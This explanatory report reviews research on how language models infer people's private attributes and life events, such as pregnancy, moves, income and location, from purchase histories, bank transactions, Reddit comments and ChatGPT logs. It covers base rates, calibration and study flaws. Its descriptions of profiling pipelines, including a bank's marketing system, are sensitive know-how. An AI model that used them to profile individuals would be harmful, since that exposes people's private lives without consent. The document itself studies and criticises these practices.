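# What language models infer about people's private lives from personal records: accuracy, overconfidence, privacy and harm

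## What it means to infer a private life from personal records

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can read a list of someone's purchases, payments, searches, messages or photos and describe in ordinary sentences the sort of life that person leads. People seldom create these records to describe themselves. An inference here is a statement about a person that the person did not make and that a reader or a program derived from such records. Companies already produce inferences in bulk. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) describes a system at a major Japanese bank that turns the payment records of tens of millions of customers into short descriptions for marketing, such as "education-investing parent".

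The same purchases can fit several explanations, most of which exclude one another. In an invented example, someone orders a second toothbrush, twenty moving boxes and a single bed frame through an online shopping account in one week. A couple may be separating, with one of them about to rent a small flat, or a new partner may be moving in with a child who needs a bed. A daughter may be leaving for university, or a widowed father may be coming to live with his son. Or nobody in the household may be moving. The family may be boxing up the contents of the attic and furnishing a spare room, or the account holder may manage an office that changes premises next month and have bought the bed for a nephew.

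### Attributes, plans and memorised facts

An attribute is a fact about the account holder's present or past, such as living alone or having divorced last year. A plan is something she intends to do but has not yet done, such as leaving her husband in the spring. The boxes are compatible with either, since people buy boxes before a move and also buy them for storage afterward.

Plans are harder to check than attributes. An attribute is true or false when a model infers it, and the person can usually confirm it. A plan may be half-formed, or secret even from the rest of the household. Waiting to see whether the event happens doesn't test the intention. A correct inference that someone meant to move counts as an error if they gave up, and a wrong inference that someone was planning a pregnancy counts as a success if they became pregnant by accident. Most of the available data concern events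 that are already over. Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2024), in *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories*, collected the orders of 5,027 American customers from 2018 through 2022 and asked them about moves, lost jobs, pregnancies, births and divorces in 2021. A model given a customer's whole history can use nappies bought after a birth, so its success is not evidence that it could have predicted the pregnancy.

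Inference also differs from the recall of memorised training data, the privacy problem that researchers have studied most. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as a model's tendency to store and reproduce particular training examples, and inference as its ability to derive hidden or sensitive attributes from the text in front of it. A model that repeats a stranger's phone number from a web page in its training data is showing memorisation. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) illustrates inference with an anonymous commenter who complains of waiting at an intersection "for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the commenter in Melbourne, because drivers there make that unusual manoeuvre. This required general knowledge about traffic but no earlier information about the commenter.

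Staab and colleagues point out that memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, whereas inference works on any text that someone supplies. Deleting a person from the training data therefore doesn't stop a model from inferring things about them from the contents of their shopping basket. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, call the two roles "model as data-store" and "model as inference engine", and they argue that research has wrongly concentrated on the first. Of 1,322 papers on privacy and machine learning from 2016 to 2025, they found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chats from direct leakage. The rest covered attribute inference, leaks through AI agents and the gathering of scattered public facts.

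### Unsupported, false and overconfident claims

An inference can be "wrong" in three ways. The records may not support it, it may be false, or its author may state it with more certainty than the accuracy of similar inferences justifies. Each of these can happen without the other two.

A claim about a household can be true, supported by the records and stated with the right confidence, and any one of these can fail without the others. Suppose a model reads an order for moving boxes and adds that there is a one in four chance the household has a cat. If a quarter of households have cats and this is one of them, the claim is true and its confidence is about right, but nothing in the order supports it. Now suppose a household buys boxes, packing tape and change-of-address cards, and a model puts the chance of a move at 90%. Nine in ten such households are moving, but this one bought everything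 for a neighbour. The claim is false, though the evidence supported it and the confidence was correct. Finally, suppose a model reads an order for boxes alone and states as a certainty that the household is moving, which it is. The claim is true and the order supports it, but only six in ten such orders go with a move, so the confidence is too high.

In practice, unsupported claims and overconfident ones are hard to tell apart. Evidence that supports "they may be moving" may not support the stronger claim "they are moving". Someone has to decide how far a claim may go beyond the evidence, and reasonable judges will sometimes disagree.

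To detect unsupported claims, researchers need to know exactly what evidence the model had. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave models three facts about an invented person, set them tasks such as describing that person's home, and had a separate model judge every claim against those facts. They call claims that go beyond the evidence over-inference. For example, "might be a night owl" counted as a reasonable inference from a remark about watching anime until four in the morning, but inferring from a job as a software engineer that the person's apartment has "a modern and functional design" counted as over-inference. An unsupported claim counted as over-inference even if it matched the rest of the invented profile, because an assistant has no access to that profile. Because the people are invented, the test cannot show how often models are mistaken about real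 people.

To establish that an inference is false, someone has to ask the person it describes. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) did this with an app that ran on participants' phones and let them judge whether inferences about them were accurate. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), 18 participants rated 215 inferences about themselves and judged 77.2% of them accurate. They also rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as of little use for the system to know, so an inference can be accurate and still go further than the person wants. A careful reader's opinion is a weaker substitute for the person's answer. Staab and colleagues created their own labels by reading the Reddit comments of the people they profiled, using search engines for the harder cases. If the same misleading clue fools both the reader and the model, this method counts the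 model's error as correct.

Detecting overconfidence requires many claims, a stated confidence for each, and the truth about all of them. A single wrong claim is not enough, because a forecaster who gave a 90% chance to something that didn't happen may still have chosen the right probability.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

How sure should a reader of the basket be? The answer depends on the base rate, meaning the share of people in a group of whom something is true before anyone looks at an individual's records. Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence, and in the form that uses odds it is a single multiplication:

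posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the base rate written as odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among people who have the attribute than among people who lack it. The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account.

Suppose 3% of households have some attribute, which is close to the share of respondents in the survey by Berke and colleagues who reported a birth in their household in 2021 (3.2%) or a pregnancy (2.9%). Suppose also that a certain basket is a strong clue, ten times as common in households with the attribute as in households without it. The prior odds are 3 to 97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 0.31, which correspond to a probability of 0.31 / 1.31, or about 24%, so more than three quarters of the households with this basket do not have the attribute.

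Of 10,000 households, 300 have the attribute and 9,700 do not. If 40% of the households with the attribute buy the basket, that makes 120 buyers. If 4% of the households without it buy the basket, that makes another 388. Only 120 of the 508 buyers have the attribute, because the group without it is so much larger.

How probable a clue makes an attribute depends on how common the attribute is. In that survey, 21.7% of respondents reported a move in the household and 1.3% reported a divorce. A clue ten times as common among people with the attribute as among those without it (a likelihood ratio of ten) would raise the probability of a move to about 73%, but that of a divorce to only 12%. To raise the probability of an attribute that 3% of people have to 90%, the clue would have to be nearly 300 times as common among those who have it as among those who don't.

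Several clues together can make an inference much stronger, but only if each adds new information. Mitsuhashi and colleagues note that baby formula, diapers and a crib bought in the same period point to a recent birth far more strongly than any one of them. Packing tape adds little to moving boxes as evidence of a move, because anyone who buys boxes, for whatever reason, is likely to need tape. A reader who treats the two as independent clues, each multiplying the odds of a move by ten, might put its probability at 76% when 24% may be closer to the truth.

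People are bad at this kind of reasoning. The usual mistake, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, is to focus on a vivid clue and ignore how common the thing was to begin with. *CogBias* (2026) traces the finding to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1973 and cites later work in which GPT-4 made the mistake about as often as people do. It also reports that stating the problem in counts, as above, reduces the error in both people and GPT-4. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports more than 5,000 trials in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also performed close to humans on a task of this type, though their reasoning was more rigid. These models are old, and the results may not hold for their successors.

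### Ranking people and stating probabilities

Studies of inference usually report one of two kinds of score, and they measure different things.

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has an attribute than to a randomly chosen person who lacks it. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means the model always orders the pair correctly. When Mitsuhashi and colleagues had a model read purchase histories for signs of a pregnancy in the household, the AUC was 0.816, so it ordered about 82 pairs in 100 correctly. With a base rate near 3%, the share of households it picked out that had a pregnancy could be far lower than 82%.

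A model is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often its claims are true. About 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability should be true, and the same should hold for every other probability. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, write this condition as P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r, where Y is 1 if the person has the attribute and 0 if not. Expected calibration error is a common measure of how far a model departs from this condition. To compute it, researchers group predictions into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of predictions that were true, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

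Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. A model that answers "3%" for every household, when 3% is the base rate, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two households apart. Pushing all of a model's scores towards 100% while keeping their order would leave the AUC unchanged but make the probabilities meaningless. Cruz and colleagues found a similar pattern in 17 models from 2024, whose answers to multiple-choice questions about people in US census data ranked those people well but were badly calibrated.

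Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the use. A marketing department that wants to find the most likely tenth of its customers needs only a good ranking, so Mitsuhashi and colleagues do not claim that their system's scores are calibrated. Calibration matters more for an assistant that tells one user something about her own marriage, because it has no one to rank her against.

### Why records mislead

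Even a perfect reasoner would make mistakes when inferring private lives from purchase records, because the records show only what was bought. The most basic problem is that they may reflect more than one person's life. In the survey by Berke and colleagues, 29.5% of respondents said two or more people shared their Amazon account. The answers started at one, which most people presumably took to mean themselves alone; if some meant one other person, sharing is more common still. Only 23.9% of respondents lived alone. The survey's questions allow for this. The one about diabetes, for example, covers the respondent, anyone in the household and anyone who shares the account, so a model can score well on it without knowing which of them is ill.

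Gifts can also lead to wrong inferences about the buyer. Someone who buys from a baby registry is usually a friend or relative of the parents, and the system of Mitsuhashi and colleagues sensibly inferred this, but few gifts are so clearly labelled. Returns are a similar problem because the order stays in the purchase history. The data of Berke and colleagues give the date, price, quantity, product and destination state of each order, but don't mark gifts or returns. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists concert tickets bought for a brother and a returned book among the things that have misled Google's assistant.

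Personal records also reflect people's work. A nursery teacher buys picture books and a landlord buys single beds, and neither purchase reflects the buyer's own home. Bank records help a little in telling work from private life, because they show whether a person paid or was paid. Mitsuhashi and colleagues point out that someone who pays a music school is probably a pupil or a parent, while someone the school pays is probably a teacher.

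Finally, personal records are incomplete. An Amazon history leaves out purchases from the corner shop, and a card statement leaves out anything its owner paid for in cash. Customers of the Japanese bank average about five transactions in six months, which cannot be more than a small fraction of a household's transactions. The absence of a purchase from the records is therefore weak evidence of anything, and people who want to hide a purchase will often make it in a way that leaves no record.

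All of this lowers the likelihood ratio. In the example of 10,000 households, suppose that gift buying raises the share of households buying the basket from 4% to 8% among those without the attribute. The probability that a household buying the basket has the attribute then falls from 24% to 13%.

### What language models add

Well before language models existed, the American retailer Target became notorious for using statistical profiling to predict pregnancies from shopping baskets. Older profiling systems either chose from a fixed list of attributes or turned each customer into a string of numbers that no human could interpret. Mitsuhashi and colleagues describe one that predicted four events (a move, a birth, a new relationship and a breakup) from sixty million debit transactions. Its developers had to design the input features by hand for one bank, and such a system needs examples of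 customers known to have experienced the event.

A language model doesn't need to be trained specifically for this task. Staab and colleagues stress that this removes the main expense for anyone who wants to profile strangers. It may also remove a safeguard, because a classifier trained on a representative sample of customers learns the base rate from that sample, while a language model has to get it from somewhere else. Cruz and colleagues therefore began each prompt by stating which population the person came from, noting that one set of scores cannot in general be calibrated to several populations at once.

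The output is also no longer limited to a fixed list of attributes. The model of Mitsuhashi and colleagues treated a personal-development workbook as a sign that the buyer had "recently initiated a mental health or therapy journey" (score 0.45), and a memoir as a sign of "a significant personal identity re-evaluation" (0.55). Such descriptions are hard to check because surveys rarely ask people whether they are re-evaluating their identity.

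A language model can also give reasons for its inference. In the hook turn example, the reason was good and a reader could verify it in a minute. But the same model could write an equally smooth paragraph for the separating couple, the new partner or the student leaving home, so the quality of the prose would not help anyone choose between them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports experiments on multiple-choice and short-answer questions in which longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

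## What purchase records reveal when checked against people's own answers

Few researchers can compare people's purchases with what they say about their lives, because retailers and banks seldom share their records. Much of the public evidence on shopping therefore comes from one dataset of Amazon purchase histories, Open e-commerce 1.0, published by Berke and colleagues.

### The Open e-commerce dataset

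Berke and colleagues recruited participants between November 2022 and March 2023 through CloudResearch and Prolific, two websites where people take part in research for pay. Each participant asked Amazon for a file of their orders since January 2018 and answered questions while Amazon prepared it. A program in the participant's browser cut the file down to a few columns, without names or street addresses. The participant then chose whether to share it, and received the basic fee of $1.50 either way. Of the 6,325 people who answered the survey, 5,027 shared their orders, for a total of 1,850,717 purchases and a median of 232 per person.

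Participants had made nearly all of these purchases before they heard of the study, so they could not have chosen them knowing that researchers would look. But a fifth of those who answered the survey did not share their orders, and people with something to hide may be overrepresented among them. The sample also underrepresents older adults and high-income households. In the sample, 3.1% of participants were 65 or older, compared with 22.2% of American adults, and 9.2% reported a household income of $150,000 or more, compared with 19.5% nationally.

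The survey answers that researchers using the dataset treat as the truth can themselves be wrong. Participants had to recall what happened in 2021 one or two years later, and to answer for the rest of their household too. If a model detects a teenager's cigarettes that the parent filling in the survey doesn't know about, its correct inference is counted as an error.

### From item names to customer profiles

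Mitsuhashi and colleagues used these data to test the profiling system they had built for a Japanese bank. The system has a language model interpret each common purchase once, then copies that interpretation to every customer who made the purchase. They estimated that having the model read each customer's purchases separately would cost $10,000 to $100,000 per pass for tens of millions of customers, and the bank would have to repeat the pass as new transactions came in.

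For each item name, the model first determines whether it needs a web search to understand the product. It can skip items that reveal nothing about their buyers. It then rewrites the name in general terms, removing the brand and packaging but keeping details that might help with an inference.

Next, a conventional data-mining program looks for patterns of one to four items that recur across customers. The language model reads each pattern once and describes the people who buy it in two ways. It chooses answers from fixed lists, each of which includes "unknown". The designers left sexual orientation off these lists. The model also writes up to three short descriptions of its own under each of three headings: demographic facts, habits and attitudes, and recent life events. It gives each of these descriptions a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the share of the pattern's buyers it fits.

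Finally, a clustering program groups descriptions that mean roughly the same thing, and the model gives each group a name, or tag. This produced 76 tags from the Amazon data. The largest, for health-conscious home cooks, covered 10,488 products, while one for people who had recently started a new medication covered 84. A customer's profile consists of the tags and fixed-list answers attached to all the patterns in their history.

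From a children's picture book, the model inferred a "household with one or more young children under age 6", with a score of 0.85. That is a sensible guess, though it will be wrong about many grandparents and teachers. For the personal-development workbook, the model chose "unknown" on every fixed list, as intended, but still wrote the free description "mental health or therapy journey", with a score of 0.45. The designers had set the free descriptions to favour plausible candidates over certain ones and left later users to discard those with low scores. If the score of 0.45 is accurate, the therapy description is wrong about most buyers of the workbook.

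Interpreting patterns instead of individual customers also spreads mistakes. If the model misreads a product, every customer who bought it gets the same wrong description. Other purchases in a customer's history can correct the mistake only if they are part of a recurring combination.

### Health, habits and life events

To measure how much information the profiles keep, Mitsuhashi and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, for the probability that each of ten attributes applied to a household. The model answered once from the raw list of purchases and once from the profile alone. The table gives the AUC for both cases; an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

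| Attribute in the survey | People reporting it | AUC from raw purchases (95% interval) | AUC from profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy in 2021 | 145 | 0.816 (0.776–0.851) | 0.780 |
| Had a child in 2021 | 159 | 0.791 (0.749–0.829) | 0.743 |
| Wheelchair use | 98 | 0.715 (0.654–0.771) | 0.705 |
| Diabetes | 613 | 0.603 (0.577–0.629) | 0.615 |
| Marijuana | 1,190 | 0.598 (0.579–0.617) | 0.578 |
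| Moved in 2021 | 1,085 | 0.535 (0.507–0.564) | 0.524 |
| Alcohol | 2,351 | 0.533 (0.513–0.552) | 0.551 |
| Cigarettes | 901 | 0.523 (0.502–0.545) | 0.531 |
| Lost a job in 2021 | 594 | 0.501 (0.473–0.528) | 0.517 |
| Divorce in 2021 | 63 | 0.492 (0.419–0.573) | 0.565 |

The average over the ten attributes is 0.611 whether the model uses the profiles or the purchases, so on the whole the profiles preserve what it could infer from the purchases. The biggest losses are for pregnancy and birth, where the names of particular products matter most.

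The model ranked households well for pregnancy and birth, moderately well for wheelchair use, and poorly for the rest. Its results for job loss and divorce were both at chance, but the job loss result is more certain. It is based on nearly 600 cases, so the interval is narrow and any ability to detect job loss must have been slight. The divorce result is based on only 63 cases, and its interval is wide enough to include a weak but real ability.

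Mitsuhashi and colleagues say in one passage that they treated people who left the life-events question blank as having had no events, and in another that they excluded them. They probably excluded them, because only 1,636 people took part in these five comparisons, and two thirds of them had moved in 2021, compared with about a fifth of all respondents. Apparently almost everyone in the group had reported some event. If so, the AUC of 0.816 measures how well the model distinguished pregnancies from moves and job losses. Its AUC could be higher or lower among ordinary households, most of which had an uneventful year.

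### What an AUC of 0.816 means for the households flagged

The share of flagged households that are really expecting a child depends on the base rate and on the threshold the model's user sets. Three assumptions allow a rough calculation. First, the scores of households with and without a pregnancy both follow a normal distribution, with the same spread. Second, 4% of households have a pregnancy, a little more than the 2.9% in the survey. Third, the threshold is set so that the model wrongly flags 10% of households without a pregnancy.

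With normal scores of equal spread, the AUC depends only on the distance *d* between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.816 corresponds to a distance of about 1.27 standard deviations between the average scores of households with and without a pregnancy. Ten percent of households without a pregnancy score more than 1.28 standard deviations above their group's average. That threshold is almost exactly the average score of households with a pregnancy, so about half of them score above it.

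Of 10,000 households, 400 have a pregnancy, and the model finds about 200 of them. It also flags 960 of the other 9,600, so about 17% of the 1,160 flagged households are expecting a child. With the survey's own pregnancy rate of 2.9% rather than 4%, the share falls to 13%.

A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more pregnancies. If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of households without a pregnancy, about 38% of the households it flagged would have one, but it would find only 15% of the pregnancies. In practice, the model may do better than this among the highest-scoring households, because a few buy things that make a pregnancy almost certain. Adjusting the threshold hardly helps with predicting moves. Under the same assumptions, a model with an AUC of 0.535 that wrongly flags 10% of the households that stayed put finds about 12% of those that moved.

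A direct test of yes-or-no answers about moving gave similarly poor results. From the raw purchases, the model identified 7.9% of the people who had moved, and 33.7% of the people it labeled as movers had in fact moved. The profiles correctly marked 31.8% of movers, but only 26.2% of the people they marked as movers had moved. If the test covered the whole sample, about 22% of respondents picked at random would have moved.

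### Why some events are easier to detect

Amazon sells prenatal vitamins, maternity clothes and newborn nappies, which few people buy unless they are expecting or have just had a baby, so these purchases are strong evidence of a pregnancy or birth. Parents also keep buying things for the child for years, and a model can often use those purchases as well as the mother's.

*Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) measured how revealing particular goods are, using data from 4,248 of the same customers. It estimated an odds ratio for each product category, meaning the factor by which a purchase in that category multiplies the odds of an attribute when the customer's other purchases stay the same. Containers for used needles had an odds ratio above 7 for diabetes, ashtrays and cigarette cases exceeded 12 for smoking,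 and rolling paper exceeded 30 for marijuana use.

When someone loses a job, the household doesn't need to buy anything new. It probably spends less and puts off large purchases, but that shows only in the dates and amounts of its orders. Mitsuhashi and colleagues define a purchase history as a sequence of item names, and their system ignores the dates. A family that stopped ordering for three months after a redundancy would look the same as one that spread the same orders evenly over the year. Divorce is similarly hard to detect, because the lawyer's bill and the second rent aren't paid through Amazon, and people buy a new kettle or a set of towels for many other reasons.

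The missing dates may also help explain the result for moves. The survey asked only about 2021, while the histories cover five years. A household that bought moving boxes in 2019 and did not move in 2021 looks like a mover but counts as a non-mover.

Another possible cause is that Mitsuhashi and colleagues dropped every product that fewer than three people had bought. They worked with 97,801 products, whereas Berke and colleagues counted 910,474 in the histories of their smaller group of customers, so the filter seems to have removed about nine products in ten. It would have removed a self-help book about separation that only one participant ordered, even though that book might have been the best clue in the person's history.

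These explanations hold only if the model's input contained little sign of the job losses and divorces it missed. The results for smoking suggest that a language model can also overlook information in its input. Berke and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the survey answers of four fifths of their customers and tested it on the rest. The classifier used only the categories of product each person had bought, without quantities or dates. Its AUC for cigarettes was 0.728, compared with 0.523 for the language model given raw purchases. For alcohol, the classifier scored 0.631 and the language model 0.533. Their scores were closer for marijuana (0.634 and 0.598) and diabetes (0.612 and 0.603).

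The comparison is not exact, because Berke and colleagues left out customers who had bought fewer than 50 different products and people who had recently stopped smoking, whom Mitsuhashi and colleagues counted as smokers. But the gap for cigarettes is large, probably because a classifier trained on thousands of survey answers can use any product that smokers buy more often than other people, even one with no apparent connection to smoking. In the same study, for example, buying pickles raised the odds that a customer was White and lowered the odds that they were Black. A language model that judges products by their meaning is unlikely to use such a link.

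We don't yet know whether a classifier of this kind could detect job loss or divorce from Amazon orders. Berke and colleagues did not try to predict life events. Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested only one language model and left the comparison with conventional classifiers to future work. A larger model might recognise more of the subtle signs, but it couldn't use dates that it wasn't given.

Shared accounts also explain some of the errors. When Berke and colleagues looked only at people who lived alone and did not share their account, the classifier's AUC rose from 0.612 to 0.819 for diabetes and from 0.893 to 0.962 for being male, but fell from 0.634 to 0.589 for marijuana. Only 61 of the 898 customers in this group reported diabetes, and a fifth of the sample was held back for testing, so the diabetes result probably depends on only about a dozen people.

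### Age, gender and income

The same purchases predicted gender much better than age. From the raw list, Mitsuhashi and colleagues' model estimated a person's age with an average error of 8.2 years. Guessing about 30 for every participant would give an average error of roughly 10 years, judging from the age groups in the survey, so using the purchases improved on a blind guess by only a couple of years. For gender, the model reached a macro-F1 of 0.814, a score that combines how many of the men and women it identified with how often those labels were right. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

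For income, the model was off by an average of 1.25 brackets on the survey's six-bracket scale. Answering "$50,000 to $74,999" for everyone in this sample, without looking at any purchases, would have given an average error of 1.27. An average error can conceal some ability to rank richer households above poorer ones, but the model's answers were nearly worthless as estimates of what a household earns. For education, the model did worse than a constant guess. Its average error was 0.90 levels on the survey's four-level scale, while answering "bachelor's degree" for everyone would have given about 0.56.

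Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) got similar results for income with a different model. Their paper, *πCreds*, proposes a system in which a language model reads someone's private records inside protected hardware and issues a certificate about that person. A landlord, for example, could rely on the certificate without seeing the records. In one trial, the researchers gave small open models between 10 and 50 purchases from the Amazon dataset and asked for the household's income bracket. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was off by 1.22 to 1.71 brackets, depending on the number of purchases and whether the researchers had removed the cheapest ones.

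The models made larger errors when given more purchases. With 10 purchases, the average error was between 1.22 and 1.27 brackets, about the same as the constant guess, and with 50 it was between 1.63 and 1.71. Each figure comes from 100 purchase histories, so small differences mean little, but with 50 purchases the models did clearly worse than the constant guess. Breckenridge and colleagues included the task as an illustration and say language models are not well suited to it. Their models were also much smaller than the best available in 2026. Still, a model that makes larger errors when given more evidence is a poor basis for a certificate about anyone's finances.

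Purchase records contain a good deal of demographic information. Berke and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's survey answers from their purchases and obtained AUCs of about 0.9 for gender, 0.868 for being 55 or older and 0.806 for being Black. A random 15% of the product categories was enough to bring the AUC for gender above 0.8. For race, diabetes and the oldest age group, accuracy was still rising when the researchers had used all their data, so a company with more customers and more kinds of purchases could presumably predict these more accurately.

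### Profiling the customers of a bank

At the Japanese bank, staff used to read individual customers' transactions and write descriptions by hand. These covered only a few groups of customers and did not include life events. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' system has replaced this work, and the bank's marketing staff can search for customers by typing in any description.

Bank records contain no product names, so each pattern consists of the other party's name and the direction of the payment. About 50,000 patterns account for most of the transactions. The designers excluded names that could belong to several companies, and the remaining patterns cover 82.6% of transactions in a representative period. The fixed lists mainly cover work and family roles, such as occupation, retirement and having children. The free descriptions cover a wider range and have produced about 149 tags, including "homeowner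 adapting to a life-stage change".

A payment to a company that offers housekeeping, babysitting and care for the elderly could be for any of these services, so the model's description of the customer is partly a guess. Its first description, with a score of about 0.45, is a busy parent in a two-income household who uses the babysitting and housekeeping. Its second, with a score of about 0.25, is a person or family using the company to look after an elderly relative. A daughter who pays for her father's care matches the same pattern as the parents of a toddler, so her profile contains both descriptions, with the wrong one ranked higher.

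Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested accuracy only on the Amazon data, and for the bank they report cost and coverage. The Amazon results don't transfer easily to the bank, which has different customers in a different country, another kind of record, and a different model (Qwen3-30B-A3B). Accuracy at the bank could be higher, since a payment to a maternity clinic is stronger evidence than most Amazon purchases, or lower, because the bank has so few transactions per customer. The bank records how often people with each tag click on its advertisements, but clicks don't show whether the tag is correct, because a customer can click on an offer for new parents without being one.

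### Forecasting life events from bank data

Banks tried to predict life events before they had language models, and they have usually attempted the harder task of forecasting events rather than detecting them afterwards. De Caigny, Coussement and de Bock (2020), in *Leveraging fine-grained transaction data for customer life event predictions*, built an early system that predicted four life events from debit transactions. It used a year of payments by about 132,000 customers of a European financial company, treated customers who paid the same shops and people as similar, and combined these similarities with ordinary customer data. Its predictions met the low standard of being significantly better than random guessing.

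Beyer Díaz (2024), in *Data-driven Innovations in the Financial Services Sector*, used twelve months of data on each of 760,438 customers of a European bank to forecast life events in the following six months. The model was a neural network designed for sequences, and its inputs included age, marital status, savings and contacts with the bank as well as payments. The AUC was 0.676 for moving house, 0.620 for the birth of a child and 0.620 for a divorce or separation. Events that the bank could see in its own accounts were easier to forecast. The AUC was 0.791 for a first job, which the bank recognised by the arrival of a regular salary, and 0.749 for retirement, which it recognised mostly by pension payments or the customer's own report.

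The low base rates make these forecasts much weaker than the AUCs suggest. Among customers aged 25 to 38, only 0.30% had a birth on record in the six months. Among the tenth of customers with the highest scores, the rate was 3.2 times as high, or about 1%. The 0.30% rate is implausibly low for people of that age. The bank counted a birth only when someone added a child's date of birth to the household's file, and many new parents presumably had no reason to. Some forecasts that Beyer Díaz had to score as errors may therefore have been correct.

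Births were harder to predict from the bank's data than from the Amazon data (0.620, compared with 0.791), but moves were easier (0.676, compared with 0.535). The Amazon orders included what parents bought after the baby arrived, whereas the bank's model had to predict some births from data that ended early in the pregnancy. For moves and separations, the bank's model probably benefited from having each customer's age and marital status, and thousands of past cases to learn from.

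The newest models of bank data are trained in much the same way as language models. In *EventGPT*, Burakov (2026) trained a network on 38.8 million transactions from about 100,000 bank customers to predict the next event in a customer's history, as a language model learns to predict the next word. Without further training, the network predicted whether a customer would make a certain kind of transaction for the first time in the following month, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.92 for five kinds. A conventional method needed 10,000 to 300,000 labelled examples to match it on four kinds and never matched it on the fifth. The bank's own records are enough to check these predictions, because they are about payments, but the records don't show why a customer paid. A first payment to a clinic might be for the customer's own pregnancy, a sister's, or a sprained ankle.

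## What writing, search histories and phone data reveal

A search, chat message or calendar entry often shows why someone went to a clinic, while a payment to the clinic doesn't. Written records can therefore reveal things that purchases leave out, such as a person's job, religion or state of mind. Studies of these records differ most in how researchers checked the models' inferences. Some researchers asked the people concerned, while others relied on their own reading of the records or on simulated users.

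### Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues published the first broad test in October 2023. They took 520 random Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from forums where people tend to mention personal matters. Nine models read the comments and gave three ranked guesses about each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right in 85.5% of cases, and one of its three guesses was right in 95.2%. It was most accurate about sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and least accurate about education (67.8%) and income (62.5%, from only 40 cases).

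The researchers wrote the labels themselves, so these percentages measure agreement with careful readers. The labelling took about 112 hours. The researchers rated how certain they were of each label and how hard it was to infer, and they tested the models only on the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of. Eight attributes for each of 520 people would make 4,160 labels, so the test covers about a quarter of the possible total. The other attributes did not count towards the score, so GPT-4 was not penalised if it invented an income for someone who had never mentioned money.

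The 85% figure therefore means that GPT-4 usually noticed a clue in a comment when a careful person would have noticed it, not that a model can find out 85% of what there is to know about a Reddit user. The test was harder for the models than for the readers in one respect, because only the readers could see which forum each comment came from, and 51 of their labels depended on it, as when someone posted in a forum for residents of one city. GPT-4 still got many of these right from the text alone.

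Staab and colleagues estimated that the models did the work 240 times as fast as human readers and at a hundredth of the cost. They also ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that removed places, ages, dates and organisations. GPT-4's accuracy about location fell from 86% to 55%, as it could still use dialect, local habits and other traces that the tool had left in. All of the models they tested are now obsolete. Later researchers have changed the test in more important ways, using private conversations instead of public posts and asking the people themselves for the answers.

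### ChatGPT histories

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age bracket, gender and country. They tested how much a model could still infer after the kind of cleaning that companies and researchers do before sharing such logs. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, first removed every message in which it found users stating their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. It then guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

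The model named the right country for 81% of users, the right gender for 76% and the right age bracket, out of four, for 52%. Answering "India", "man" and "25 to 34" for everyone would have been right for 43%, 66% and 40%. The messages therefore improved accuracy by 38 percentage points for country, but by only 10 for gender and 12 for age. A conventional classifier trained on the same messages predicted age almost as well as the language model.

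The result for country has some simple explanations. Many Brazilians write in Portuguese, which is almost enough to identify their country in a group from these four countries. Zaman and Garimella are also inconsistent about what they removed from the text. In their introduction, they describe a program that removes named entities such as people and places, but in their methods section they say they used its output for a separate count of disclosures. If city names were still in the text, the 81% result is less surprising.

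Zaman and Garimella stress that the information appears early. For gender and country, the median correct prediction was stable after the first 5% of a user's history, though this excludes users whom the model never classified correctly. Reading the rest of the history raised accuracy from 73% to 76% for gender and from 59% to 81% for country. For Brazilians, however, accuracy on country fell from 94% when the model read a quarter of their messages to 81% when it read all of them. Breckenridge and colleagues had also found that more data made income estimates less accurate.

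The errors fell mostly on certain groups. The model recognised 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and it classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed 95% of Indians correctly, compared with 53% of Pakistanis. It did not identify a single one of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations that the model had written for its guesses and found four recurring associations:

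- questions about programming, Linux or finance suggested a man;
- advanced technical skill suggested someone in the West;
- fluent English without local expressions suggested an American;
- an interest in current software or trends suggested someone young.

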